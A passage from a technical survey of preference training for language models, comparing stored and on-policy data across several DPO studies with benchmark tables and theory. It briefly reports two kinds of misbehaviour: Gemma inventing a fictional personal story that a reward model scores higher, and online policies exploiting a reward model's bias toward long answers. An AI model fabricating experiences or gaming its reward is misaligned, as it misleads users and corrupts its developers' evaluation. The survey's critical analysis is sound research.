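Continuing from a few borrowed words made up about three-quarters of the difference in ArmoRM score and left the text almost as close to the policy. Rewriting made up the whole difference, but the text still differed considerably from the policy's own style, and the trained model did no better than with purely on-policy data. When Wang and colleagues trained with WPO's weights, rewriting did better than continuation on AlpacaEval 2 (75.7% against 73.1%) and worse on Arena-Hard (61.0% against 63.7%). This suggests that reweighting can compensate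 for some of the mismatch that remains after rewriting.

The trained model did best with openings of 10 tokens or fewer, although ArmoRM's scores rose until the opening reached about 50 tokens. Sampling temperature also explains some of the method's lead over on-policy data. The continuations used a temperature of 0.6 and the on-policy responses used 0.8. With both at 0.8, the method scored 70.6% on AlpacaEval 2, and its lead fell from 3.5 points to 2.2. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method led by about 2.5 points on both benchmarks.

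InCo-DPO goes beyond a fixed dataset, taking only its prompts from UltraFeedback. Qwen wrote the response openings, and every label came from ArmoRM, a reward model that Wang and colleagues did not fit to the stored pairs. ArmoRM also labelled the samples for their on-policy baseline. Before this training, Gemma's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 47.9%. On-policy samples labelled by ArmoRM raised it by 20.5 percentage points, and adding Qwen's openings raised it by another 3.5. A developer with only the stored judgements can't count on either gain.

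The outside labels can also be wrong. One prompt asked for a specific time the writer had made a positive difference in someone's life. Gemma replied that, as a language model, it had no such experiences, and ArmoRM scored this reply 0.08. When given the opening "A few years ago", Gemma invented a story about tutoring a girl named Sarah, which scored 0.23. DPO would treat the made-up story as the better answer. Wang and colleagues present the example as a success because the score went up.

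They also tried pairs like SPIN's, in which Qwen's complete answer was always chosen and the policy's own answer was always rejected. Even after they dropped every pair in which ArmoRM scored Qwen's answer lower, the trained model did worse than with on-policy pairs. They attribute this to forcing the choice, which distorts the preferences when the policy's answer is better, but the filter should have removed those cases. Another possibility is that the policy learns to recognise which model wrote an answer rather than how good the answer is, because the same model's answers are always chosen. If so, SPIN has the same risk whenever the stored answers come from a different model.

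A version of InCo-DPO could stay within a fixed dataset by taking its openings from the stored chosen responses and its labels from a judge fitted to the stored pairs. Wang and colleagues did not test this version. The openings would be only as good as the stored responses, and the judge's accuracy would be less certain because the policy would have written part of the text being scored.

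## When does stored data do as well as on-policy data, and how little fresh data is enough?

If the stored responses are much better than anything the policy writes, they can be better training data than its own samples. Whether they are depends on the dataset, the model and the preferences it has to learn.

### Where the best responses lie

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to say when on-policy sampling helps. According to the paper, its value depends on how close the highest-reward responses are to what the reference model usually writes, and on how well the preference data match the reference model's responses.

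To control both conditions, they built tasks in which the reward depended only on the length of a response.

| Task | Best response | Stored responses | Effect of fresher samples on PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min Length | as short as possible | similar to the reference model's | faster learning |
| Skew Length | as short as possible | 95% cut to much shorter lengths | faster learning, with larger gaps |
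| Mode Length | average length | similar to the reference model's | hardly any |

PPO used 64 responses per gradient step in every run, but the policy generated between 64 and 256 at a time. When it generated more than 64, the later steps trained on older samples. A reward model fitted to the stored preferences scored the responses, so these results use no new labels.

The choice of loss mattered under the same conditions, when the best responses were unusual for the reference model. In those cases, offline DPO did much better than fine-tuning on the chosen responses, while on Mode Length the two did about equally well. On-policy DPO did best on Min Length and Skew Length. Offline methods may therefore be enough if the reference model already writes roughly what people want.

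Length, though, is unusually easy to improve by sampling. Some samples are always a little shorter than others, so the policy can reach very short responses gradually. A weak model that never writes a good answer to a hard question can't improve gradually in this way.

### Two stages of training

In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found that several models learned more from stored data than from on-policy data. They trained five models with DPO for two rounds. Each round used either UltraFeedback's stored responses or two new responses to each prompt from the current policy. PairRM, an existing small preference model, labelled both kinds of pair, so even the stored responses had new labels. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

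| Training data | Llama-3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| Stored | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| On-policy | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Stored, then stored | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Stored, then on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 | 7.7 | 2.0 |
| On-policy, then stored | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 2.8 |
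| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 2.2 |

Llama-3 gained more from on-policy data than from stored data at every point. Phi-2, Qwen and Pythia always did better with stored data, and a first round of on-policy data made all three worse than before training. Zephyr gained more from stored data in the first round (12.7 points, compared with 5.6 from on-policy data), but after a round of stored data it gained more from on-policy data (12.5 points, compared with 3.0 from more stored data).

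The figures for the three weakest models are noisy. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 5% has a standard error of up to about 0.8 points, and many of the differences are no larger than that. Still, stored data scored higher in all nine comparisons for these models.

Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing training into two stages. In the first, "preference injection", the policy rarely writes a good response, so it can learn little from its own samples, and diverse data help most. In the second, "preference fine-tuning", the policy can already write good responses, and high-quality data help most.

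They tested this on Zephyr with a third dataset, in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote both responses in each pair. These responses were also off-policy for Zephyr, but less diverse and of higher quality than UltraFeedback's. GPT-4 preferred them to UltraFeedback's chosen responses 58.8% of the time, after a correction for length.

| Source of both responses | Gain from the fine-tuned model | Gain after a round of stored data |
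|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 12.7 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3 | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Zephyr itself | 5.6 | 12.5 |

In the first round, Llama-3's responses were about as useful as Zephyr's own, so UltraFeedback's advantage did not come simply from its being off-policy. In the second round, Zephyr's own responses added 4 points more than Llama-3's did, either because they were on-policy or because PairRM scored them higher.

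Sun and colleagues measure "diversity" by the difference between the log probabilities of the two responses in a pair, so it describes contrast within pairs, not variety across the dataset. UltraFeedback often pairs responses from models of very different ability, while the other two datasets pair two samples from the same model. The early stage may therefore need pairs with a clear difference in quality more than variety. The second stored round also repeated pairs that Zephyr had already learned from, which probably helps explain why that round's gain was small.

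These results seem to contradict those of Tajwar and colleagues, probably because the stored data came from different sources. Tajwar and colleagues found on-policy sampling most useful when the best responses are far from what the model usually writes, as they are for a weak model. On Min Length, the stored responses resembled the reference model's, but UltraFeedback contains answers from much stronger models, which a weak policy might not produce even after sampling for a very long time.

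### How to tell which stage a model is in

The test that Sun and colleagues propose is simple:

1. For each of 2,000 prompts, take two new responses from the policy and two stored responses.
2. Have the preference model compare each new response with each stored one, which makes four comparisons per prompt.
3. Calculate the share of comparisons that the policy's responses win,
$$\text{boundary score} = \frac{V_{\text{on}}}{V_{\text{on}}+V_{\text{off}}}$$
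where $V_{\text{on}}$ and $V_{\text{off}}$ are the numbers of wins for new and stored responses.

The next round should use stored data if the score is below 0.5 and on-policy data otherwise. (One of the paper's captions puts $V_{\text{off}}$ in the numerator, but the algorithm and the reported scores require $V_{\text{on}}$ there.) The fine-tuned Zephyr model scored 0.40, winning about 3,200 of 8,000 comparisons, and rose to 0.66 after a round of stored data. Llama-3 started at 0.62, and Phi-2 never got above 0.25 with DPO.

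For the five models trained with DPO, the score correctly predicted which data was better in 14 of 15 cases. The exception was Zephyr after an on-policy round. It scored 0.58 but gained 8.5 points from stored data and 5.5 from on-policy data.

Sun and colleagues also trained three of the models with SLiC, where the score was right in eight of nine cases. In the ninth, Llama-3 had reached a 28.9% win rate after a round of stored data, and its score of 0.66 indicated that on-policy data should come next. That round cut its win rate to 12.7%, while more stored data left it at 28.2%. The same sequence worked well with DPO, so even when a policy writes better responses than the dataset contains, training on them can go badly.

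Sampling and comparing take about 3% of the computation of one pass through the training data, but the test's result depends on the preference model. A developer who has only the stored pairs could train a preference model on them and run the same test, but that model would have to compare stored responses with new samples unlike those it was trained on. If it scored unfamiliar responses too low, the test would favour stored data for too long.

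### Does the chosen response matter most?

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* finds that the quality of the chosen response matters far more than the quality of the rejected one. Its experiments start from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. An outside reward model with 27 billion parameters sorted five responses per prompt into quality tiers, so the pairs depend on new labels even though the training is offline. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for two sources of prompts. The model scored 12.7% before preference training.

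| Chosen | Rejected | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | High | 19.6 | 33.6 |
| Best | Worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |
| High | Worst | 17.4 | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 17.0 | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 15.2 | 25.8 |

On UltraFeedback, replacing low-quality chosen responses with the best ones added 10.7 points. Replacing high-quality rejected responses with the worst added 2.9.

Improving the chosen responses also widens the gap between chosen and rejected responses, so the table alone doesn't separate the two effects. In a further experiment that did separate them, improving the chosen responses while holding the gap nearly constant added 7 to 9 points, whereas widening the gap with the chosen responses held fixed added only about 1 point.

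The theory behind this finding treats the chosen and rejected responses as independent draws from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

If $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the right side equals $\pi_w$, so the policy imitates the chosen responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* takes this as support for the view that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve.

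But developers usually set $\beta$ well below 1, and under the formula the best policy can then show a trait far more often than the chosen responses do. Suppose that 60% of chosen responses and 40% of rejected ones name a source, while the reference model names one half the time. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy names a source 69% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, it does so more than 99.9% of the time. The difference between the chosen and rejected distributions determines the direction in which the policy moves away from the reference model, and a smaller $\beta$ lets it move further.

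A second theorem covers online DPO in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the current policy writes the rejected ones. For small $\beta$, the gradient is approximately

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\;\approx\;\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

The first term is supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, and the second is a mild KL penalty. As with SPIN, treating every response the policy writes as rejected has almost no effect on average.

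The training itself needs no judge, because it always treats the policy's response as the worse one. It reached 37.6% on UltraFeedback and 19.0% on Open Assistant 2, compared with 35.8% and 18.7% for supervised fine-tuning on the same chosen responses. Ordinary offline DPO with the worst stored responses reached 36.5% and 20.9%, so making all the rejected responses on-policy brought no consistent gain.

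### Learning from the difference between two weak responses

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) started from the same Tülu 3 checkpoint and seem to have reached the opposite conclusion in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They propose that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses, which they call the delta, even when both are worse than what the model already writes.

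Their first experiment used only a fixed dataset. They removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model that public ratings placed about level with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or higher, and kept the recorded preferences among the rest. DPO on these weak pairs raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average over eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 59.0, while supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses lowered it to 54.0. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, DPO raised the average from 63.9 to 64.5, and fine-tuning lowered it to 56.1. DPO's gains were small, but they required no new labels and no responses as good as the model's own.

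A test with an artificial goal shows the effect more clearly. Before training, the smaller model put an average of 5.9 bold section headings in a response. Geng and colleagues trained it with DPO to prefer responses with three headings to responses with two, and it then wrote 81 per response, turning almost every word into a heading. Fine-tuning on the responses with three headings reduced the number from 5.9 to 4.4, and DPO on pairs with three headings on each side hardly changed it from 5.9. The formula for $\pi_{\text{DPO}}$ allows this kind of extrapolation, which is dangerous here because none of the pairs penalized a response for having too many headings.

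They then built a full preference dataset from weak models. Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters wrote every chosen response, and the 1.5-billion version wrote every rejected one. Ranking responses by model size is an easy way to produce new labels, and these agreed with GPT-4o's labels 80.5% of the time. DPO on these pairs raised the Tülu 3 model's average over eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The official Tülu 3 preference data, which has responses from much larger models and labels from GPT-4o, raised it to 63.0.

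Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression. A student model learns to prefer one teacher's answers to those of a weaker teacher. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosine similarities between the true parameters and those of the student, the better teacher and the worse one. Training can improve the student if

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)\;>\;\alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\,e_\Delta\rangle$$

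where $e_0$ is the part of the student's normalised parameters that points away from the truth, and $e_\Delta$ is the same part of the difference between the teachers. Training also has to stop before the student starts to copy the teachers' mistakes.

Suppose $\alpha_0 = 0.8$, $\alpha_c = 0.3$ and $\alpha_r = 0.1$, so the student is right about 80% of the time and the teachers 60% and 53%. The left side is 0.072. If the three models' errors are unrelated, the right side is typically around 0.07 in size with 100 parameters, about as large as the useful signal, but only about 0.007 with 10,000. This is because unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions, so they rarely reinforce each other. Language models trained on much the same text may well share errors, which would weaken the guarantee.

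A positive delta between chosen and rejected responses doesn't always improve the model. Over 21 pairings of Qwen models, benchmark gains grew with the average quality gap until it reached about 0.55 points, as scored by GPT-4o on a five-point scale, and then levelled off. Training the Tülu 3 model to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's responses to those of the 32-billion or 14-billion model made it worse, and both the chosen and rejected responses became less probable. Geng and colleagues suspect that the harm came from lowering the probability of rejected responses that were far better than the policy's own.

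### Can these findings all be right?

Geng and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen responses matters, up to roughly the level of the model being trained. When the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the chosen responses, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose only from 12.2% to 15.8%, compared with 36.1% when the 3-billion-parameter model wrote them. Some of the chosen responses in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* may also have been below that level, in which case better ones should help a lot. Even its pairs with low-quality chosen responses improved the AlpacaEval 2 result, as delta learning predicts.

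The measured gain also depends on the benchmark. Moving from low-quality to the best chosen responses added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 but only 3.4 on MMLU, a test of knowledge, and 1.1 on school mathematics. An average over eleven mostly factual and reasoning benchmarks would show a much smaller effect than AlpacaEval 2. Researchers still dispute whether chosen responses well above the policy's own level bring further gains. The average that Geng and colleagues used had nearly levelled off by that point, and nobody has compared the quality tiers directly with the starting model's own responses.

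The evidence on rejected responses is easier to reconcile. Zhou and colleagues found with WPO that training benefits more from rejected responses that the policy is likely to write. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* mostly varied the quality of the rejected responses, rather than how likely the policy was to write them. When its experiments mixed in some on-policy rejected responses, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%. With poor chosen responses, the same change added only 1.9 points.

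That gain disappears in the theorem on online DPO because the policy writes every rejected response and no judge selects among them. The mixing experiment used on-policy responses selected by quality, which requires labels, and kept most of the stored pairs. Together, the results favour pairs whose chosen response is at least about as good as the policy's own and clearly better than a rejected response that the policy might have written.

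### How fresh do the samples have to be?

In the mixing experiment, the gain came from making only 10% of the data on-policy, and 20% did no better (39.2%). A small share of fresh data may therefore be enough when the stored chosen responses are good. However, the score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, fell by about 2 points.

A developer can also refresh all the responses, but less often. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, call this semi-online training. One copy of the policy generates responses while another trains on them, and every $s$ steps the generating copy receives the trained copy's weights. Training is fully online when $s = 1$ and offline when the generating copy is never updated, because every response then comes from the starting model.

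They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on mathematics problems and general instructions. A program checked each mathematics answer against a reference solution, and an outside reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the responses to general instructions, so all the runs, including the offline ones, use new labels. The table shows accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems and scores on two instruction-following benchmarks.

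| Weights updated | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Never (offline) | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | unstable | unstable |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Every 5 steps | not reported | not reported | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Every step (online) | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |

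For math, updating the response-generating copy of the model every 100 steps worked as well as updating it every step. The offline run scored about 5 points lower on Math500, even though its responses came from the starting model and the same program had checked them. For instruction following, updating every 10 steps recovered almost all of online training's advantage over offline training on AlpacaEval 2, but well under half of it on Arena-Hard. Updating every 5 steps came close to online training on both.

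The large gap on instructions probably overstates the value of fresh data. Those runs used only 1,000 prompts, and a full pass took 32 steps, so an offline run of 1,500 steps would have repeated the same pairs about 47 times. Lanchantin and colleagues reduced the effect of this repetition by choosing the best checkpoint with a held-out test. They also report that the online and semi-online policies exploited the reward model's bias toward long answers. The online run that did so well on AlpacaEval 2 also lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%.

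Other evidence also supports using somewhat stale samples. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, light shuffling did little harm, but heavy shuffling removed most of the benefit. Tajwar and colleagues found that PPO could take eight gradient steps on each sample without doing worse on the Min Length task. For a simpler method that only imitates the best samples, two steps per sample worked better than one, but many more slowed it down. PPO is less affected by reuse because it limits the influence of samples that have become too unlikely under the current policy.

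These last results from Tajwar and colleagues used a judge fitted to the stored preferences, so refreshing the data occasionally can work without new labels. It may be safer than constant refreshing when the judge is poor, since each self-labelled round made the policy worse in Zhang and colleagues' noisiest setting. Lanchantin and colleagues did not test this case, because their labels came from a checker and an outside reward model.

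Refreshing the data can also be selective. MetaAPO, the method in *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025), goes through the stored dataset once, in parts. It scores each stored pair by how well the current policy already agrees with the recorded preference, compared with the reference model. A small two-layer network turns that score into a weight between 0 and 1, which guides where the policy generates new responses. The policy then trains on a weighted mixture of stored and new pairs, and MetaAPO periodically retrains the network to better estimate where new responses will help.

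Selective sampling reportedly saves 42% of the cost of online annotation (judgements on new responses). For a developer who can't buy any judgements, it would have to work with a judge fitted to the stored pairs. It would then save computation and let fewer of the judge's mistakes into the training data, provided it doesn't pick the prompts the judge gets wrong most often.
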